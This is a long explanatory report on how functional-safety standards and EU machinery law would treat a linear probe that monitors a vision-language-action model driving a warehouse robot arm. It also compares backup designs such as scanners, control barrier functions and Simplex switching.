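Table A.2 of IEC 61508-3, on software architecture, has an entry for "artificial intelligence – fault correction". *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) gives its rating as "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. The table is neutral at SIL 1 (*AI at work*, 2021). The arm's protective stop needs SIL 2, so the entry counts against the probe if it covers every use of AI.

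Readers disagree about how much the entry covers. Zhang and Li took it to mean that developers can't use the standard to verify control software based on neural networks. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) connects the entry with dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself during operation. Dynamic reconfiguration has its own row in the table, with the same rating from SIL 2 upwards.

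Braband, of the rail company Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland, read the entry narrowly. They take it to cover control systems that use AI to respond to their own faults, which would make the systems unpredictable. AI that performs the control task itself is a feature of the system, not a reaction to a fault.

The standard's explanation, in IEC 61508-7, supports the narrow reading. It says AI can be efficient in diverse channels because "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications". That describes a program built from explicit rules, such as an expert system, rather than a neural network, whose weights are not derived from a specification.

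A probe that requests a stop detects an error without correcting it, so on the narrow reading the rating doesn't apply. If the probe altered the model's activations to steer the arm away from a person, it would come much closer to fault correction. But the explanation also mentions fault forecasting and supervisory actions, which closely resemble what a probe does, so a cautious assessor could still ask for a justification. TR 5469 reports that both entries are under review for future editions.

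Table A.2 also lists diverse monitors, which check another program by different means. The monitor can share a computer with the function it monitors if the two are independent, or it can have a separate computer. Annex A of TR 5469 allows such a monitor to use AI. A probe on its own controller resembles the version with a separate computer, but the monitored computer calculates the probe's entire input, so the assessor would have to decide whether the probe is separate enough.

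### Which parts of the probe are ordinary software?

TR 5469 sorts AI into three technology classes, according to how well known methods can support a safety claim:

- Class I: Developers can build and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: Existing standards aren't sufficient, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
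- Class III: There are no known methods that would achieve it.

One product can contain elements from different classes. The report's example is a deep learning model, probably in Class II or III, that runs on C++ libraries in Class I. It doesn't classify probes, but its criteria suggest the following for the arm:

| Element | Class | What existing methods can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
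| Code for the dot product and threshold | I | Whether it calculates the score correctly and on time | Nothing specific to AI |
| Software that runs the model's layers | I | Whether it executes the network as designed | Nothing specific to AI |
| The probe's weights and threshold value | Probably II | Whether the installed numbers match the approved version | Whether they detect danger in new scenes |
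| The model's weights up to the read-out layer | II or III | Whether the installed numbers match the approved version | Whether the activations represent a person in every relevant scene |

The probe's code only multiplies, adds and compares. Annex A goes through the tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row, and most of the listed techniques apply easily to such code. The software that runs the model's layers is far larger, but developers can still specify it, apply coding rules and compare its results with a reference calculation.

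The weights already cause problems at the specification stage. Annex A gives the example of a goal to detect all pedestrians, which developers would have to turn into precise requirements that also cover someone in a wheelchair. The weights are also hard to trace to requirements. A line of code that compares the score with the threshold has an obvious purpose, but the probe's 2,317th weight doesn't implement any particular requirement. Nobody can tell by looking at that weight whether it should be 0.31 or 0.13.

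TR 5469 allows learned weights in Class I if engineers can analyse and verify them after training. It also says that engineers can often set the parameters of a simple model, such as a linear function, by hand. A linear probe is a linear function, so a manufacturer might claim Class I for it.

That claim depends on what the inputs mean. Suppose a stop rule uses the speed v at which a person and the arm approach each other, in metres per second, and the distance d between them, in metres. The arm needs 0.5 seconds to stop, so the rule could be

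s = 0.5v − d

with a stop whenever s is zero or more. At 1.6 metres a second and a distance of 0.7 metres, s is 0.1 and the arm stops. An assessor can check the 0.5 against the stopping time and would notice if someone had typed 0.05. The probe's formula has the same form, but its first weight of 0.8 applies to an activation that doesn't measure anything in particular, so there is nothing to check it against.

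Interpretability research could narrow this gap. TR 5469 notes that people sometimes extract knowledge from a model and rewrite it as traditional software, which existing standards can handle. The named features in the monitor by Ahmed and colleagues are a step in this direction, but a name that describes a feature accurately in the test recordings might not do so in a new warehouse.

The network that supplies the activations is the hardest part to classify. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, explains that a deep learning system is too complex to describe fully, which makes it difficult to evaluate fully. The arm's network could be in Class II if its developers found methods for every property that matters to safety. Otherwise it would be in Class III, and according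 to TR 5469, there are no known adequate methods for using Class III technology in a safety function.

### Does the probe's simplicity help?

Some checks are much easier on a small linear probe. It has no memory, so the same activations always produce the same score, and engineers can test it one vector at a time. They would have to test a recurrent probe on whole sequences. Annex A suggests limiting the size of a learned element by its number of parameters instead of its lines of code, and the probe's 4,097 parameters are very few for a learned element. But the probe can't work without the network's early layers, which have far more parameters.

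One technique in the standard's tables is to test a program until every branch has run. The probe's code has a single decision, whether the score reaches the threshold, so two tests are enough. In the earlier examples, the activation (2, −1, 0.5) stops the arm and (−1, 2, 0.5) does not, so testing both gives 100% branch coverage. A probe with useless weights would also get 100% from two tests, one on each side of the threshold. According to Annex A, this kind of coverage reveals less about a network than about traditional code, and covering the range of possible inputs can be difficult.

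Developers can also prove things about a linear probe. If no activation changes by more than ε, the score can't change by more than

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

For the weights (0.8, 0.4, −1) and an ε of 0.01, the limit is 0.022. For a probe with 4,096 activations, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and the same ε, the limit is about 4.1. A change of that size in the probe's score could easily turn a clear stop into no alarm.

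Even a tight limit would apply only to changes in the activations. TR 5469 warns that deep networks can be extremely sensitive to small, seemingly random changes in their input, so a barely visible change in the camera image could shift the activations by far more than 0.01. A proof that starts from the image has to include the network's layers, and TR 5469 says extending such guarantees to large networks remains a challenge.

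An example in TR 5469 has the same basic layout as the arm and its probe, with a large network followed by a simple check. A mobile platform carries materials around a warehouse. Its cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to whatever appears at each pixel. Ordinary software turns these distances into a three-dimensional view and requests a protective stop if something is too close. TR 5469 puts the network in Class II and the other components under existing standards.

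This network is easier to test than the arm's, because every pixel has a correct distance. If the network estimates that a shelf is 5 metres away, engineers can check with a laser and find that it is only 2. The example calls for performance measures at the level of pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets. It also calls for independent verification and a decision in advance about when testing is complete. The arm's activations have no such reference values, so its developers can only test the network and probe together.

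The platform is an illustration, and TR 5469 gives no test results or SIL for it. The example does suggest a better design for the arm, in which the network outputs the distance to the nearest person and a simple rule decides whether to stop. With that design, though, the manufacturer would be building a person detector instead of a probe.

### Building a safety argument from data

For AI that existing standards don't fully cover, TR 5469 proposes a "three-stage realization principle". The stages are acquiring the data, learning from the data and from human knowledge, and processing new inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, developers decide which properties they want, choose methods to achieve them and set criteria for accepting the result. For the probe, this could look as follows:

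| Stage | Desired property | Possible acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring data | Variety | The recordings include every posture and lighting condition in the hazard analysis |
| Learning | Consistent labels | Two people label each episode independently, and a third labels a random 10% |
| Processing | Verifiability | The miss rate stays below an agreed limit in a test whose size the builders fixed in advance |

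The labelling criterion comes from the report's example of a car that has to recognise lane boundaries. All the criteria support an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for instance because the developers have reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

The arm's network went through the same three stages before anyone trained the probe. A manufacturer that bought the network from another company may not have the training data or know how the labellers worked. Braband and Schäbe expect developers to disclose the model to the assessor and to show that the training data are representative. They considered relying on failure-free operating hours instead, but concluded that these are too hard to accumulate, so analysing the model remains necessary.

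They also suggest reserving part of the allowed rate of dangerous random failures for the AI's errors. The hardware in the arm's signal chain has 6.87 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which would leave about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of the PL d limit for the network and probe, or one dangerous error in 365 years. This includes the network's errors in the calculation, but it treats systematic errors as random.

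Others would rely less on the SIL. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German research project ExamAI, argues that rules for selecting techniques by SIL can hardly work for machine learning. It proposes using an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the chosen measures are sufficient for the particular machine. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution, also concludes that AI needs alternative safety arguments, because its methods differ so much from those in conventional standards. An assurance case would let the arm's manufacturer explain why a probe is useful without having to fit it into tables meant for handwritten code. It would also leave more to the assessor's judgement, since no table shows when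 the evidence is sufficient.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, is more sceptical of TR 5469 itself. He argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 can't handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse, and that using statistics instead remains controversial. He also objects that TR 5469 describes AI as a source of knowledge that ordinary software consults, for example to make a prediction. His counterexample is an aircraft with adaptive controls, where the network helps produce the commands that move the control surfaces. The arm's probe fits TR 5469's description reasonably well because it outputs a prediction, but the model it reads sends movement commands to the motors.

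### Rules in preparation

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will have requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of experts in AI and functional safety. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. ISS lists Part 3 as a committee draft, so its text can still change considerably.

These documents will matter more once the third edition of IEC 61508 is in force. BSI reproduces the draft scopes of Parts 1 and 3. The Part 1 scope covers Class I algorithms directly, but Class II algorithms only together with the additional requirements in TS 22440. The probe's code could therefore follow IEC 61508 alone, while its weights would need TS 22440 as well. The Part 3 scope mentions all three classes but does not make clear how the software requirements apply to Classes II and III.

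The draft of Part 4 that IEC circulated in 2025 adds definitions of the AI classes, diagnostic functions and levels of independence, all of which would affect a probe. In Part 3, IEC has incorporated a 2016 specification on reusing existing software and extended it to SC 3 and SC 4. A manufacturer might try to use this route for a purchased model, but would presumably still need separate evidence for the model's weights.

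IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026 and scheduled circulation of the final draft for 24 August. The 2010 edition, including the disputed entry in Table A.2, applies until the new edition replaces it.

Carmakers already have a more detailed document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), which they use with ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. It has separate chapters on assurance arguments, safety requirements for AI, data, testing and safety analysis, and it also covers field data, retraining and renewed approval after the product's release. IEC 61508-3 has nothing comparable for training data. The arm's manufacturer could do a similar safety analysis of its data set, which might reveal that nobody crouches in any recording. But the document is for road vehicles, so following it wouldn't show that the arm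 meets a machinery standard.

The American technical report *Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications* (ANSI, 2020) gives machine builders guidance on applying functional safety principles to AI, and on communication between safety engineers and data scientists who may know little about machine hazards.

### What would a certificate cover?

In 2020 Braband and Schäbe wrote that they knew of no published complete safety argument for any AI application. Their statement is six years old and does not cover arguments that manufacturers kept confidential.

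A certificate for AI software doesn't necessarily cover anything the software has learned. TR 5469 mentions that TensorRT, which converts trained networks into a form that runs efficiently, is certified. Such a certificate can support the claim that the arm's computer executes its network correctly. But if the network encodes a crouching worker as a box, a computer that executes it correctly will reproduce the mistake.

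A manufacturer who buys a certified monitor should therefore check whether the certificate covers the trained weights or only the software that runs them. The certificate should also specify the safety function, the SIL or PL, the conditions of use, and the exact versions of the probe and the model it reads. If the supplier later retrains either of them, the manufacturer needs confirmation that the certificate still applies.

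## What does European machinery law require of such a monitor?

Following a standard is voluntary, but every machine sold in the EU must meet the law's health and safety requirements. From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets these requirements and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. According to DGUV's information page *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no transitional phase in which manufacturers can choose between the two laws. A warehouse arm that goes on the market on 19 January 2027 must therefore still meet the Directive.

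### When is a probe a safety component?

The Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure meant to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. A probe that triggers the arm's protective stop fits this definition even if it has a 10% miss rate, though that rate affects whether the arm is safe enough to sell.

The definition of a safety component is narrower. It can be hardware or software, but it has to meet four conditions:

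- Its maker designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function.
- A company places it on the market independently of the machine.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers people.
- The machine can work without it, or with a normal component in its place.

Suppose a software company sells the probe as an add-on for robots that run a particular vision-language-action model and advertises it as protection against collisions. The probe meets all four conditions, since the arm can pick goods without it. The company then has a manufacturer's duties, including a risk assessment, technical documentation and the CE marking.

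If the arm's manufacturer trains the same probe and builds it in, the probe is part of the arm's control system, and the manufacturer has to show that the whole machine complies. The probe isn't a safety component, because nobody sells it separately.

Annex II gives examples of safety components. Item 18, software that ensures safety functions, covers a separately sold probe. Item 19 covers safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That phrase also determines who has to assess the product.

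### Who assesses the probe?

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. Annex I lists the exceptions, and those in Part A need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, describes the six categories in Part A as having a higher risk factor. Four are conventional equipment, such as vehicle lifts. Item 5 covers self-evolving safety components that use machine learning. Item 6 covers machinery with such systems embedded in it, and the notified body only has to assess those systems.

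The manufacturer can ask the notified body to approve its quality system, examine a sample of the product or inspect every unit. Inspecting each one would hardly be practical for a fleet of 1,000 arms.

Part B is more lenient. Manufacturers can assess these products themselves if they follow harmonised standards that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant requirements. The list includes protective devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions. Robot arms aren't in either part, so the possible outcomes for the probe are:

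| Probe | If it is self-evolving | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately, reports people within reach | Notified body | Self-assessment only if harmonised standards cover everything |
| Sold separately, predicts the model's mistakes | Notified body | Self-assessment, with the same condition if it counts as a logic unit |
| Built into the arm | Notified body, for the embedded system only | Self-assessment |

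Even for a built-in probe, the notified body could have extensive work to do, because it would presumably also want evidence about the model layers that supply the activations. A company that sells only the probe may not have that evidence.

### Is a frozen network self-evolving?

The arm's model and probe learn before delivery and then stay fixed. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether they count.

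The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that they do, and would include pre-trained networks and even reinforcement learning systems frozen after training. In its view, the risk comes from the unpredictability of learned systems, whether or not they are still learning. A frozen network still responds to scenes that were not in its training data, and its responses come from training rather than hand-written rules. Intertek cites "expert interpretations" without naming the experts, and it sells AI assurance services, so it would benefit from this reading.

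The criteria for Part A partly support Intertek's argument. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or methods for assessing the risks of a new technology are uncertain. Both could be true of a frozen network. The narrow reading, which covers only systems that keep learning, would also mean that items 5 and 6 apply to almost no products. TR 5469 doesn't allow learning during operation for any AI that could affect a safety function, so few manufacturers are likely to build a product that does this.

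But the wording of the Regulation fits the narrow reading better. If every trained network were self-evolving, "self-evolving" would add nothing to the phrase that follows it, "using machine learning approaches". Annex III requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its lifecycle. It also mentions a "learning phase" in which the machine or its operators might change settings. Both passages seem to describe a machine that keeps changing after delivery, whereas a frozen linear probe always gives the same activations the same score.

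Intertek acknowledges that most machine learning systems in use have fixed parameters, so the choice between the two readings affects most products in this field. The narrow reading seems more faithful to the text, but if an authority later disagreed, a manufacturer that had relied on it would have sold robot arms without a compulsory assessment and might have to withdraw them.

Retraining makes the boundary less clear. The model isn't evolving by itself if engineers retrain it every month, test it and decide whether to release it. But "partially self-evolving" would be a fair description if the arms uploaded their recordings every night and received new weights in the morning without anyone's approval, even though the weights never changed during a shift.

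### Waiting for the Commission's guide

The European Commission's guide to the Regulation could settle the question in practice. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025), which is drafting it, had a 41-member subgroup on AI safety functions and software as a safety component, and planned for three teams to write draft texts by January 2026. The group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes a "wide variety of positions", which led the subgroup's leader to write a base proposal for everyone to comment on.

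The editorial group still hadn't fully approved the draft AI chapter in October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. On 5 November the Commission's expert group endorsed four other chapters, including one on protecting control systems against corruption. When IBF Solutions updated its page on 11 November, ten weeks before the Regulation applies, the AI chapter and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were still missing. Those notes could matter for an arm on a mobile base. The Commission planned to publish the complete guide by the end of the year.

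IBF Solutions reports that a joint position presented to the expert group asks for the AI requirements to be delayed by at least 24 months from when the guide's interpretation is complete. The European Commission confirmed that the guide won't be binding, according to the draft minutes of the group's April meeting (*10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026). A court could therefore still read "self-evolving" differently from the guide.

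### What Annex III would require of the arm

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements, which apply no matter who does the assessment. Under section 1.2.1, neither a fault in a control system's hardware or logic nor an error in its logic may lead to a hazardous situation. Taken literally, this rules out any monitor with a miss rate above zero.

Under the annex, if the state of the art can't fully achieve an objective, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible. This wouldn't help much if a probe were the arm's only protection, because an assessor could reply that a laser scanner is also part of the state of the art and that the manufacturer could have fitted one.

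Under section 1.4.3, on protective devices, people must not be able to reach parts while they are moving. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 80 centimetres in the half second the arm needs to stop, so the alarm has to come while the person is at least that far outside the arm's reach. A probe that predicts the model's mistakes might not react if a person walks up to an arm that is working normally. A probe that signals when people are nearby would suit this requirement better.

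The same section requires the arm to stop, or not to start, if a component of the protective device is missing or fails. The probe's controller can halt the arm when activations stop arriving, but the manufacturer would need another test to detect a processor that miscalculates the early layers.

**Settings.** Section 1.2.1 prohibits the machine or its operators from changing settings if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. The probe's threshold is such a setting, since raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses. A warehouse manager tired of interruptions would have a strong reason to raise it, so the manufacturer would have to lock it.

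Section 1.1.2 requires manufacturers to enable users to test safety functions, where applicable, and to supply any special equipment needed. Users of a light curtain can interrupt a beam and see whether the machine stops. For a probe that detects people, the manufacturer could supply a dummy to put in the arm's path. For a probe that predicts mistakes, the user would have to induce one, perhaps by playing the model a stored scene known to cause an error. Either test can show that the probe's signal still reaches the brakes, but not that its miss rate is still what the manufacturer measured.

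The control system must log safety software versions uploaded after the sale and data about interventions, and keep the log for five years after each upload. If the model's early layers were part of the safety function and the manufacturer retrained the model every month, the log would cover 60 versions.

The duty to record safety-related decisions applies only to machinery with self-evolving behaviour that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, so the dispute affects this requirement too. The manufacturer must keep the data for a year, but the Regulation doesn't specify how detailed they must be. At ten scores a second, a probe on a continuously running arm would produce about 315 million scores a year, which is little data. Saving all 4,096 activations behind each score, at four bytes each, would take about 5.2 terabytes. Investigators would need the activations to check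 whether the probe had calculated a score correctly.

Control systems of this kind must also not let a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Position checks can easily keep the arm within its movement space, but the task is harder to define for a model that accepts any written instruction. The manufacturer would therefore have to decide which instructions the arm may carry out.

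Section 1.1.9 requires manufacturers to identify the software and data critical for compliance and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. If the probe has a safety function, its weights and those of the early layers would surely be critical. The arm must also be able to show which safety-relevant software is installed and collect evidence of any modification.

A customer who changes the arm can take on the manufacturer's duties. For example, the warehouse company might retrain the model to move the arm faster than the manufacturer planned for, so that the existing scanner can no longer stop it in time. If the company then has to add a protective device that requires changes to the safety control system, it has made a "substantial modification" and must assess the modified arm and declare that the arm complies.

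### What changed in July 2026?

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, also sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. An AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law requires a third-party assessment. Machinery was originally in Section A of the Act's Annex I, where these requirements apply alongside the product's own law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to Section B, where only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly.

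EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer won't have to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the Commission must add the requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are legal acts it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

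The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a memorandum from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. The rules on data could make a difference for the arm, because IEC 61508-3 has no detailed requirements for training data.

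The omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, but not the Machinery Regulation's. Under the AI Act, a component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component also qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure endangers people or property. Unlike the Machinery Regulation, the AI Act doesn't require a safety component to be sold separately, so a built-in probe can qualify under the AI Act alone. The arm's vision-language-action model could also qualify under the AI Act, because its mistakes can injure people.

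The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the omnibus became law, includes examples that closely resemble the probe. The draft counts both supervising another system that performs a safety function and triggering a safe stop as safety functions. It treats AI safety components in both Part A and Part B of the machinery list as high-risk, even if the manufacturer may assess a Part B product itself. On that reading, a probe built into the arm would be high-risk only if it were self-evolving, so the meaning of "self-evolving" could also decide whether the 2028 requirements apply to it.

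Supporters of the move saw the earlier arrangement as double regulation. The machine builders' association VDMA argued in PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* that the law already strictly regulated machine safety, including the use of AI, and that the extra burden would hurt small and medium-sized companies. Critics in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* object that AI is taking over functions that mechanical safeguards or human judgement used to perform, and that its failure can kill or seriously injure workers.

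Both arguments depend on delegated acts that the Commission has not yet written. If the acts carry over the AI Act's requirements in full, manufacturers will avoid duplicate paperwork and workers should lose little protection. The critics' concern would be justified if the acts were weaker or late. From January 2027 to August 2028, manufacturers have to apply the existing Annex III to learned safety functions, with few requirements specific to AI.

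### What harmonised standards do

If a product conforms to a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but then has to show by other means that the product meets each of those requirements.

The Machinery Directive has about 800 harmonised standards, including both parts of the robot standard ISO 10218, but the Machinery Regulation needs its own list. At the April 2026 meeting, the European Commission described the first listing decision as upcoming and a priority, so no standards were yet listed under the Regulation. Reviewers were comparing about 670 existing standards with the new requirements. According to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report from the construction equipment industry, the Commission intends to carry over the vast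 majority but will restrict listings where a standard doesn't cover new requirements, such as those on AI. The arm's manufacturer might therefore be able to rely on ISO 10218 for the stop circuit but not for the probe.

The dispute over "self-evolving" therefore matters less for now for a separately sold probe that detects people. Even if the probe belongs in Part B, its manufacturer needs a notified body until harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements, including those on AI. The dispute matters more for a built-in probe, because the manufacturer of an arm outside Annex I can assess it without following any harmonised standard.

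Until machinery standards for AI are available, the omnibus allows manufacturers of high-risk systems to follow harmonised standards under the AI Act instead. Those who do are presumed to meet Annex III's requirements for high-risk AI. Manufacturers can keep using certificates issued under the old Directive until they expire, but may need a supplementary certificate for the new AI requirements.

The UK Government sought views through its *Machinery safety legislation call for evidence*, which closed in October 2025, as it considered its response to the EU's reforms. In Northern Ireland, the omnibus's amendments to the Machinery Regulation apply, according to the Department for the Economy.

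## How could a machine use a probe without depending on it?

Most of the probe's difficulties with the standards and the law arise because the manufacturer claims it as protection. The manufacturer can avoid them by building the arm so that people stay safe even if the probe never works. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends this approach for AI in general. It argues that engineers need to understand a critical component almost completely, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. It therefore proposes guarding the AI with a hierarchy of less complex systems, some of them conventional and highly assured.

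The warehouse arm could use a probe without depending on it in several ways. With an early slowdown, a laser scanner and a speed monitor protect people, and the probe only slows the arm before the scanner has to stop it. With a safe envelope, a conventional supervisor corrects any movement that would bring the arm too close to someone. In a Simplex arrangement, a simple backup controller takes over from the model when a certified rule or the probe triggers it.

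| Design | What the manufacturer credits | What needs certification | If the probe misses an error | If the probe raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early slowdown | The scanner's protective stop | Scanner, speed monitor, stop circuit | The scanner stops the arm | The arm slows down for no reason |
| Safe envelope | The supervisor's limits on movement | Distance sensor, supervisor, drives that enforce the limits | The supervisor still corrects the movement | The arm approaches people more slowly than necessary |
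| Simplex | The switching rule and the backup controller | Sensors, rule, switch, backup controller | The rule switches later, but still in time | The backup takes over unnecessarily |

### Slowing the arm early

The scanner has to trigger while the arm still has room to stop. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre a second, the electronics need 0.15 seconds to react and braking takes 0.35 seconds. The arm travels about 33 centimetres in that time and a person walking towards it covers 80 centimetres, so the scanner must trigger when the person is at least 1.13 metres away, ignoring measurement errors. If the arm moves at 0.25 metres a second and brakes equally hard, 43 centimetres is enough.

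The manufacturer could therefore have the scanner monitor a smaller area when the arm is slow, so that people can work closer to it. But if the area shrank as soon as the probe requested a slowdown, and the drives failed to respond, the arm would approach at full speed with less than half the distance it needs. The scanner may switch to the smaller area only when the certified speed monitor has measured a low speed. The probe's request should go to the ordinary controls and have no effect on the scanner.

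The benefit of the probe is that the scanner has to act less often. Suppose there is one demand a year on the protective stop, which fails on one demand in 1,000:

1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻³ hazardous events a year

If the probe prevents 80% of the demands, the result is

0.2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁴ hazardous events a year

In a fleet of 1,000 arms, that is one event every five years instead of one every year. The manufacturer can't claim any of this gain if the probe is uncredited, so the protective stop needs PL d with or without it. The probe still makes these events rarer, and the manufacturer can check the reduction in demands by counting scanner stops. The fleet should have about 17 a month with the probe and 83 without it.

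This calculation is valid only if demands are rare. When the arm heads for someone every 5 hours, as in an earlier example, a broken scanner soon leads to an accident whether or not the probe works. With one demand a year, a monthly test of the scanner would usually find the fault before the next demand.

The scanner must also be as reliable for the remaining demands as for those the probe prevents. Suppose a fifth of the demands occur in dusty air, where the scanner fails 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.025% in clean air. Its average failure rate is still one in 1,000. If dust also obscures the camera's view, the probe might prevent every demand in clean air and none in dusty air. It would then prevent 80% of the demands, but hazardous events would fall only from 10⁻³ to 8 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

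### Keeping movements within a safe envelope

A supervisor can limit what the model does without knowing why the model does it. The simplest limit would be a low top speed everywhere. Clause 10.2.3 of TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) warns that simple limits can restrict the AI so much that the machine behaves like the limiter, which cancels the benefit of using AI. The report suggests control barrier functions for machines that take time to respond to a command.

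A control barrier function is a formula, h, that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. For the arm it could be h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance to the nearest person in metres. The supervisor then enforces

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where the constant α sets how quickly the arm may use up its remaining distance. If α is 1 per second and the person is standing still 1 metre away, h is 0.5 and the arm may approach at up to 0.5 metres a second. At 0.6 metres, the limit is 0.1 metres a second, and at 0.5 metres it is zero. The supervisor passes on any command within the limit and otherwise chooses the closest permitted one.

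A moving person is harder to protect. If someone 1 metre away walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres a second, the rule requires the arm to retreat at 1.1 metres a second, which may be impossible. The designers would have to allow for walking speed when they choose the margin, and add a certified stop for when no permitted command exists.

*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests this kind of filter on vision-language-action models. These models plan a group of movements at once, so the paper applies the distance limit to the whole group instead of correcting each movement separately. In a test on a real robot, the arm took a detour around a fragile bottle and completed its task. An envelope therefore doesn't have to stop the work, although a bottle is much easier to avoid than a walking person.

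The guarantee depends on an accurate measurement of d, so the distance has to come from a certified sensor. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter guided instead by the model's attention, a measure of which parts of the input the network draws on most. Such a filter may be useful, but like the probe, it depends on what the model has recognised. A manufacturer seeking certification would do better with a geometric limit and a separate sensor.

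The probe could make the envelope more cautious by reducing α when its score is high. Halving α halves the speed at which the arm may approach someone who is standing still. Increasing the 0.5-metre margin instead could cause harm. If a false alarm raised the margin to 0.8 metres while someone stood 0.7 metres away, h would suddenly become negative and the arm would have to back away, possibly into another person. The probe must also never be able to make the limits less strict than their certified values.

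### Switching to a backup controller

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup controller doesn't need to do the same job as the model. The arm's backup only has to brake smoothly and keep hold of the load. A second copy of the model would be a poor backup because it would make the same mistakes.

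The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still succeed. Control engineers calculate a region of attraction, the set of states from which a controller is certain to bring the machine to its target state. For the arm at full speed, the backup can prevent a collision only if the person is at least 1.13 metres away when the monitor triggers the switch. A probe's score doesn't correspond to any distance, so the probe might not raise an alarm until the person is 0.6 metres away, which would be too late. The certified rule should therefore use measured distance and speed, and the probe should only be able to trigger the switch earlier than that rule would.

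Nesti and colleagues tested their design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. The neural network and the safety functions shared one chip, separated by a hypervisor. They mention that the monitor could also read the network's activations, but in both tests it relied on the machine's physical state. For the rover, they set limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles.

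With this protection, the model may operate only where the backup is certain to work. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to ease this restriction for mobile robots by providing several backup controllers and calculating the safe region for the current situation. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

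Some monitors can prove that a state is safe. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) calculates upper and lower bounds on a machine's state, using assumed limits on disturbances and sensor noise. If the whole interval lies within the safe range, the machine is safe. Otherwise the result is undetermined. A low probe score does not prove that the machine is safe. But Lan and colleagues simulated a car's cruise control, which a few equations can describe. Their method also needs bounds on the network's output, which would be very hard to calculate for a large vision-language-action model.

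Nothing else in the machine should be able to suppress the certified rule. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarms unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of those two still counted as healthy even though its commands were no longer reaching the pumps.

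False alarms can be dangerous too. In 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 registered a failed data connection because the roll rate exceeded its plausibility limit of 40 degrees a second. The plane had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The resulting reset blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. A sudden stop could similarly tip the warehouse arm if it was carrying a heavy crate at full reach, so the manufacturer has to show that the backup is safe in every state where the probe can trigger it.

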